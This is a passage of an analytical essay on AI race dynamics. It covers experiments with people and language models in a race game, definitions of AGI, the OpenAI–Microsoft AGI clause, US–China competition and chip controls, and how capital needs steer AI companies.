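The Gemini models were more reckless than people at nearly every risk level, but they also responded more to changes in risk. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average rate of choosing Unsafe was 33%, so it probably chose Safe nearly every time at 60% too. This policy is sensible against a copy of itself, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe at 10%, but much less at 60% and 90%. An extreme policy can therefore result from a good understanding of the game as well as from a fixed habit.

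Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. The difference is less surprising because the human games came from 340 different people, whereas sixty games by one model are closer to one person playing sixty times. Nobody has compared a model's games with those of one person playing that many times.

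The models' choices depended heavily on a line in the prompt describing the executive they were playing. Changing that line from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the average share stayed between 49% and 62%, whichever gamble they had picked beforehand. A company that asked such a model how fast to move might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

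The reported races with three, four and five companies used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless with three companies than with two, but the two sets of races were not closely matched. Adding companies also changes the payments. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two companies but loses 0.2 points a round with five. These races therefore can't test the prediction, made by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that more companies make a race more dangerous.

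In these larger races, the relationship between position and Unsafe choices varied with how the executive was described. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led or shared the lead. With the most risk-seeking descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that it was in the lead because it had often chosen Unsafe, a problem that also affects the human data.

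It is also unclear how well some of the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of questions that required calculating an expected payoff. It chose Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time, depending on the story used to present the same rules. A much stronger model such as Claude Opus 5 probably understands the game better, and its sharp response to risk is consistent with that, but the test on Qwen2.5-7B can't confirm it.

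### What carries over to companies

The largest gap in the human experiment is that no group developed the technology alone, so we can't tell how much of the 56% came from competition. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, so some players may have chosen it for the money even without a rival. Kirchler and colleagues address this better because they varied the incentives to compete.

The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to AI companies. In the sample race, a setback cost B £2.21, which it had held for only a few minutes. An executive who might lose a company or cause a disaster has far more reason to study the risk. But the rewards are larger too, so it is hard to know whether real stakes would make people more or less cautious. The game also gives the whole prize to whoever is half a step ahead, while in the AI industry a company in second place still has customers, and Google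 recovered from tenth place within about two months. The fear of falling behind should therefore be stronger in the game than in the current market, unless company leaders believe that the first to reach AGI will take nearly everything.

The game also differs from real AI development in who bears the risk. In the game, a rival's setback never hurts a careful player, and a player who loses the race is completely safe. A real AI disaster could hit every company and the public. In the formal models, this shared risk weakens a company's own reason to be careful. It also means that a reckless company endangers people who never agreed to take part, and some leaders would refuse to do that even if refusing hurt them. The experiment measures neither effect because its players could harm only themselves.

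Players also saw every choice their rival made, and the rival's points, progress and accumulated risk, whereas AI companies see far less of one another. If people really do copy their rivals, they copy caution as well as recklessness, which would help a company that slowed down visibly. But outsiders could not tell whether caution or technical trouble had delayed Google's flagship model. Without something like embedded evaluators, they might likewise not recognize that a company had slowed down for safety.

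Executives can also do things that the players could not, such as talk, sign agreements and ask governments for rules. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, added a regulator to a simpler game. Copies of one language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played a developer, a regulator and a user. In one version, the user could see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the AI product. In single-round games, this moved the GPT-4o players towards trust, strict enforcement and safe development, but the Mistral players ended up with little trust. Because the results depend so much on the model, the study is weak evidence of how real developers would respond to a regulator.

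Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which people act out an AI race between states and companies. Gruetzemacher, a researcher who works on the game, told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables. This is an organiser's impression, not a measured effect, but a race between two anonymous players leaves out this influence.

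## How the idea of AGI raises the stakes

In the race experiment, a company that finished half a step ahead took the whole prize. Falling slightly behind matters less in ordinary technology markets. A phone maker that releases a new model a few months late loses some sales and tries again the next year, and nobody expects one good phone to end the competition. The idea of AGI gives AI companies a finish line. Some company leaders also say that the first to reach it may keep most of the rewards, and that this could happen within a few years. People who believe this can see a short delay as a permanent defeat.

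### Where the finish line is

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", a test that would be hard to apply. "Most" might refer to the number of jobs or to their pay, and OpenAI does not say whether the systems must also do physical work such as laying bricks and caring for patients. The work that counts as economically valuable can also change. When machines do a task cheaply, its price falls, and work that only people can do may become a larger share of the total value. People once earned a living by doing sums, but few people now count a pocket calculator as progress towards AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives an even looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work.

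Other definitions reflect other concerns. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, traces an early one to a 1997 discussion of international security. Under that definition, AGI had to be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Google DeepMind's scale has five levels, from "emerging" systems about as good as an unskilled person to "superhuman" ones that outperform everyone, and a company can move up it without reaching a point that counts as winning.

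Dario Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, chose a more distant goal, superintelligence. In June 2025 he gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

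Nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, so no company can prove that it has built it. If one claimed to have done so, its rivals would have little reason to stop. The vagueness also makes a limit harder to agree on. Companies could promise to halt at a certain amount of training compute, which outsiders can roughly estimate, but if they promised to halt just short of AGI, they would argue about what counts as AGI.

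### The prize and the deadline

In 2023, Anthropic was seeking $300 million from investors at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In pitch documents obtained by TechCrunch and quoted in AIwire (2023), Anthropic told investors that its models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

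Anyone who accepted this prediction had a strong reason to invest at once, because the money would be worth much less to a company that had already lost. The pitch is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thought would persuade investors than of what its founders privately believed. But a company that raises money on such a promise also commits itself to being among the leaders when the date arrives.

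Amodei has since made a similar argument about countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He thinks powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the regular gains that developers get from adding compute, hold for another year or two. The leading AI companies are only weeks or months apart, so the comparison applies to them only if something lengthens their leads.

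Anthropic repeated some of these large claims when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Reuters had already seen a draft in which the company argued that AI could change the world economy more deeply than the industrial revolution, electric power or the internet had. Anthropic also warned in the draft of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is somewhat better evidence than an essay because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, although a company commits itself to very little by saying what AI "could" do.

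In its S-1 filing, Anthropic links both the potential reward and the urgency of pursuing it to self-improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. In June, Anthropic had warned that such AI could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade was likely to determine whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace large parts of society. That September, he told the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

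Such a view does not require much confidence in AGI. Suppose a company would lose $10 trillion by missing the arrival of superintelligence, and could prevent this by spending an extra $200 billion now. The spending would be worthwhile if the probability of that arrival were above 2%. A leader who thought superintelligence was probably decades away could still decide to hurry. The same reasoning can favour caution, since a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify an expensive delay. A leader who considers only the potential gains will underrate the reasons to wait.

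### The contract in which AGI had a price

For almost seven years, reaching AGI would have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This suited a company that had begun as a non-profit, because investors could earn a good return from ordinary products without owning a technology that might transform the economy.

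OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). The charter's definition would have done little to settle a dispute, because lawyers could have argued for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work".

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a more concrete definition of AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

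Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. A very good shopping assistant that carried adverts might pass this test despite being useless at most jobs, while a system that could do most jobs might fail it if several rivals sold similar systems and pushed the price down. The test makes sense as a contract term, though, because it meant Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

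OpenAI and Microsoft's disagreement about AGI became one about money. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Each side held the view that suited its position in the contract. Both may have been sincere, but outsiders could learn little about the state of AI from either view.

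The companies rewrote the agreement in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it would have to keep its models below an agreed compute limit, set well above what developers then used to train leading models.

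In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. The table compares the two versions. It draws on the announcements from 2025 and from OpenAI (2026), and on OpenAI's comment about research rights in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
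| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 whatever happens to the technology, up to a total cap |

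By the time of the April deal, the October revision had already guaranteed Microsoft access to models built after AGI. Only Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to OpenAI's research and its share of the revenue still depended on AGI. Several news reports on the deal described the AGI clause as one that could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, which was mostly out of date.

That share was 20%, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. If OpenAI had sales of $50 billion a year, it would have saved $10 billion for each year earlier that the panel ruled. The actual payments are harder to establish. According to leaked documents cited in Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft received a net $865.8 million from revenue sharing in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft's total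 revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, but the main uncertainty is how much of that was payment for computing.

Cloud sales, rather than AGI, seem to have prompted the final renegotiation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft was concerned that this would break their existing contract. The new deal let OpenAI use other clouds and gave Microsoft predictable payments. It also freed Microsoft from what the person who explained its position to the Financial Times called "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

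The terms each side accepted are some evidence of what it expected. Microsoft gave up exclusivity partly to remove the clause, so it presumably thought an early declaration was possible. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying as soon as the panel verified AGI. If its leaders had been confident of a ruling in 2027, the deal would have meant accepting about three more years of payments. Perhaps they expected the panel to be slow, or the new cap made the payments tolerable. But access to Amazon's customers that spring seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to end the payments early.

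### The case against the goal

Some researchers think AGI is a bad goal even for people who want AI to advance. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal but mean different things by "AGI". They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers who say that a system will eventually do everything can put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to test whether it works. In their view, commercial incentives and luck also strongly influence which goals the field adopts. They would rather researchers pursued many specific goals and involved a wider range of people in choosing them.

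The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, is more concerned with power. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that the promise of AGI ends debates that ought to continue. For example, someone who believes that AGI will soon solve climate change may see little point in objecting to the electricity that data centres use. In an essay for the institute, the journalist Brian Merchant presents OpenAI as a product of Silicon Valley when interest rates were close to zero and investors were looking for the next billion-dollar startup. Anthropic's 2023 pitch fits this account reasonably well, although investors were still willing to fund it after interest rates had risen.

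Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that the AI race has a finish line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption. These happen at different speeds, and adoption is usually slow because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factories gained little from electric motors at first because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. If they are right, no model will win the race for its owner as soon as it is finished, and a country or company that adopts AI well might do better than the one that invented it.

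Sales figures can make adoption look faster than it is. Microsoft said in the spring of 2026 that its AI business was on course for sales of more than $37 billion a year, up 123%. But about 70% of its AI revenue in the year to June probably came from OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s AI Sales Mostly Come From OpenAI, Disclosures Show*. Much of that was OpenAI buying what it needed to build and run AI, so the revenue from OpenAI reflects demand in the rest of the economy only indirectly, through OpenAI's own customers.

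Supporters of the goal can answer that the companies believe what they say, and that much of it has proved true. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter long before it had a popular product to advertise. Amodei notes that in four years, models have gone from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the result in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

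These results seriously weaken the view that the forecasts were mainly salesmanship. They also pose a problem for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice, because a general-purpose model did both jobs. If researchers had followed that advice, they might have built a separate system for each job, and perhaps neither would have worked as well. But nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if companies had spent it on particular problems in medicine or energy.

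The results are weaker evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. A proof doesn't depend on customers, and a computer can check it. Software is also unusually easy to test, and AI companies are full of programmers eager to use AI. Hospitals and building sites will be slower to adopt it. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, and there has been extraordinary progress in 2026 in a part of that work where progress was always likely to come early.

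### Whether the first to arrive stays ahead

How soon very capable AI will arrive is a separate question from whether the first company to build it will keep its lead. Three companies might build AGI within the same month next year, or AGI might take 30 years and then leave one company permanently in charge. Progress in mathematics and software is mainly evidence of how near AGI is, but the fear of coming second depends at least as much on whether a lead would last.

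So far, individual leads have been short. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as playing catch-up to Anthropic despite its head start from ChatGPT. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz notes, and Google rose from tenth place on the Intelligence Index to first in about two months. Breakthroughs have also come close together. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. Anthropic posted its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), and one of its internal models had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release.

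Anthropic's 2023 prediction could still prove right in a weaker form. It concerned the cycles after 2026, which have barely begun, and it may have been more about newcomers than existing rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all strong contenders in 2023 and now lead the field together, while Meta and xAI have spent heavily without catching them. If the leaders are hard to catch as a group but keep overtaking one another, a company risks far less by falling a month behind than by falling a year behind. It could then take some extra weeks for safety testing without much risk, at least under present conditions.

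Those who expect a lasting lead usually reply that self-improving AI will change the conditions. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another, and each company's AI doubles in capability, on some agreed measure, every six months. The leader's AI is then always about 26% more capable. If research speeds up at both companies until capability doubles every month, the follower is still two months behind, but the leader's AI is four times as capable.

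Faster progress therefore widens the gap in capability even though the follower arrives no later than before. To keep the prize, the leader would have to do something decisive within those two months, such as securing most of the available chips or disabling its rival's systems. Otherwise the follower would soon have everything the leader has now. The follower might even close the gap by hiring the leader's staff or training on its models' answers. It would fall further behind in time only if the leader's progress sped up more than the follower's, for instance because the leader's unreleased model could accelerate research and the follower's model could not. This version of the argument deserves the most attention because companies do hold back their strongest models.

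The large cloud companies are betting that no single company will take all the gains from AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in the summer of 2026 that no single model would dominate, and Nadella has said that the public would not accept a few companies and models controlling AI's development, as reported by 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. They have a commercial reason to hope so, because they rent computing to many AI developers and are building their own models. But Amazon has also invested in line with this view, agreeing to put $50 billion into OpenAI in February and up to $25 billion more into Anthropic in April. It would not have invested in both if it had been sure that one of them would take everything and had known which.

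The United States government now describes AI as a contest with a single winner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official use, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. At the signing, Trump, thinking mainly of China, said that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there is "probably not going to" be a second place. The new term covers the ordinary software that agencies already run as well as anything that might one day surpass the best human experts, so it is useless as a threshold for a law or a treaty.

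## Rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down

The officials who describe AI as a contest with a single winner mostly mean a contest with China, and company leaders give the same rivalry as a reason they can't stop. They argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will carry on and catch up. The Chinese Communist Party can direct those companies, so an authoritarian state would then control the most capable AI. It could use that AI to monitor and silence its citizens on a scale human police could never manage, and to gain a military advantage over democracies.

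Rivalry with China gives the leaders of AI companies a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one. Losing customers to Google for the sake of safety mainly hurts shareholders, but a chief executive who believes that caution would hand a decisive technology to a dictatorship may feel obliged to keep going.

### How companies and officials use the argument

In its March 2025 response to the White House's call for proposals for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was narrowing. It used the rivalry to support most of its requests. It wanted the federal government to override state laws on the security of frontier models, partly because states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the government instead.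 It also wanted the right to train on copyrighted work, arguing that if Chinese developers alone had unrestricted data, "the race for AI is effectively over" (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025).

Most companies would like free training data and fewer rules even without a foreign rival, so the submission is weak evidence that rivalry with China changed what OpenAI wanted.

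Anthropic has used the argument mainly to support limits on chip sales. In January 2026, Amodei called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him arguing for quick action because China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expected those years to be the critical period for building powerful AI.

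Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does nothing, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or overtake them. Anthropic argues that a long lead would also improve safety, because companies in a close race test their models less before release and governments hesitate to regulate them. The early model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since the winner in it takes fewer risks when the runner-up is further behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in closing the loopholes, which would hold back competitors that often charge less.

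The ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the deadline. In January 2025, Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved it to 2028. A slip of a year or so is small for such a forecast, but if the critical period is always said to be starting now, there will always be a reason not to slow down.

By September 2026, senior US officials were arguing more strongly than the companies that rivalry with China was a reason not to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China were ahead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Trump also cited the rivalry when he dismissed calls for a slowdown.

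### How far behind China is

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the three-to-ten-month lag of those models roughly indicates how far behind China is. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies keep their strongest models private for longer. Amodei wrote in November that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

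Chips explain much of the gap. The think tank IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies close about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

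IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much lead American companies would lose in a slowdown. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so each halving of it removes a little over three months of lead. If American companies gave up half their compute, their 13-month lead would shrink to just under ten months, and distillation would reduce that to about three. If they gave up three quarters, no lead would remain after distillation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

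ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Besides distilling American models, they can wait for training data to become cheaper, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and get ideas from published research or spies. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind. On that view, part of China's speed comes from America's, so speeding up is a poor way for American companies to extend their lead.

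American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic reports early signs that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious use have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and most of the steps it takes. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in programming, which is also the most useful ability for automating AI research. An average lead of seven months may therefore overstate the American lead in the ability that matters most to the argument against slowing down.

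China's shortage of chips looks likely to last. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Critics of export controls say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, with limited success. Anthropic is not neutral on this issue, but executives at Chinese AI companies also say compute is a main constraint.

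### Whether China is in the same race

The date in OpenAI's warning matches the target in a 2017 Chinese government plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is an ambitious industrial policy, but it doesn't mention a race to superintelligence. Beijing's more recent AI+ Initiative gives priority to using AI in the economy and the state, as Anthropic itself notes. A government that mainly wants better factories and more efficient offices can achieve much of that with models that are seven months old.

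Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win a race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. But a company without enough chips can make little progress toward such a goal unless the state helps it or it can keep copying American work.

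The Chinese government could also change its mind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws. A Chinese analyst responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. This was one analyst's reaction, not government policy, but it suggests how American progress could lead China to become the competitor that American companies say they fear.

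### How talk of a race can help create one

"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the language of a race does harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes careful discussion seem dispensable. Such language can also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety and the risk of conflict grows. A Chinese official who reads that the winner will dominate everyone else has good reason to ask for a larger budget, and American companies can then cite that budget as proof that they were right.

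*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further, arguing that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They ask what China would do if the United States were about to succeed.

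A decisive American advantage in AI would have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, so China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It might hold off if it did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no one to race. It might also hold off if it did not know about the project, but so large a project would be very hard to hide. If it held off because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave the United States spare time for safety. Good security would protect the American lead from theft, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

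The race could end badly for the winner even without a war. A lead would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which is also when developers would find it hardest to keep control of the system. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and other Americans as over China. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

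Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. A government that regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous will build it. But the example leaves out war, and if racing also raises the risk of a ruinous conflict by more than about ten percentage points, holding back is safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

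They model the full situation as a stag hunt. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that valued winning more would need to be more confident that its rival would hold back.

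This criticism applies to a race for decisive superiority. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without joining such a race, and Anthropic says much the same in its May paper, where it rejects the idea of a finish line. But in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Beijing might see little difference between that and a decisive advantage, especially if the democracies also had a two-year lead in AI that improves itself.

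### What remains of the rivalry

China and the United States would have different governments and conflicting interests even if nobody talked about a race. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the population, and argues that better AI would make such repression cheaper. It also cites Chinese companies' weaker safety practices. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and transparency, and don't show which country's companies would be more likely to lose control of a powerful system.

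Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs AI for defence and can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, drones and factories. He would ask whether a particular advantage would let one side do something the other couldn't counter, and for how long. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons would be a serious threat, however it ranked on benchmarks.

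### A halt, a delay and a speed limit

Rivalry with China is a fairly strong argument against an open-ended halt by the United States alone. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies would probably catch up in seven to 14 months, depending on how much they could still learn from existing American models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

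Using rivalry with China as an argument against every limit on AI companies requires an estimate of how many months each limit would delay them. An audit or a duty to report incidents might delay them by a few days. Even a long delay before release could leave the gap between American and Chinese companies almost unchanged. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months while continuing their research, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. To support its case against state safety laws, OpenAI would need to show that those laws would delay research by a meaningful share of the American lead. By September 2026, Altman had moved away from using the argument so broadly, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

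Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes a position between these two. He thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they lead. That limit makes his plan difficult, because he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, while his own estimate of the lead is usually no more than six to 12 months. The United States would therefore need either a longer lead or China's agreement, and he asks for both. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei wants Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

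He suggests an agreement to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", he writes, "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose that a speed of 1 means one month of ordinary progress per calendar month, and that automated research could raise the speed to 3. The United States starts seven months of ordinary progress ahead.

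| American speed | Chinese speed | American position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 months ahead |
| 2 | 2 | 7 months ahead |
| 3 | 1 | 31 months ahead |
| 2 | 1 | 19 months ahead |
| 2 | 3 | 5 months behind |
| 0 | 1 | 5 months behind |

If both countries slow from a speed of 3 to 2, the United States keeps the same lead and both gain time for safety. If China lacks the chips to automate its research, the United States can slow down alone and still pull further ahead. But if China can reach a speed of 3 and breaks an agreement to slow down, it overtakes the United States within the year, just as it would if the United States had stopped while China advanced at ordinary speed.

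Chip controls make that last danger less likely, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The newspaper applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is far behind may race while the leader pauses. In that model, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. A chip shortage would still limit how fast China could race, but it would also give Beijing a reason to see the safety proposal as containment, which is how Chinese state media described it.

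Both sides would also need a way to check an agreement. Governments could count missile launchers by satellite, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when they were writing and imagined a separate state programme. Today, the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, so inspectors would probably need access to the companies themselves. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

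## How the need for capital steers a company

Chinese AI companies struggle to get enough chips, while American ones can get far more if they can pay for them. Better models need more compute, and suppliers want contracts signed years ahead, so Anthropic and OpenAI have to promise the money before they know what they will earn. A company that has signed must find customers or investors to cover the payments. A visibly better model attracts both, but building one takes still more compute.

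OpenAI (2026) called this cycle its "flywheel" when it announced on 31 March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A year earlier it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month at the time of the 2026 round, so investors were paying about 35 times a year's sales, which few would do unless they expected the company to grow.

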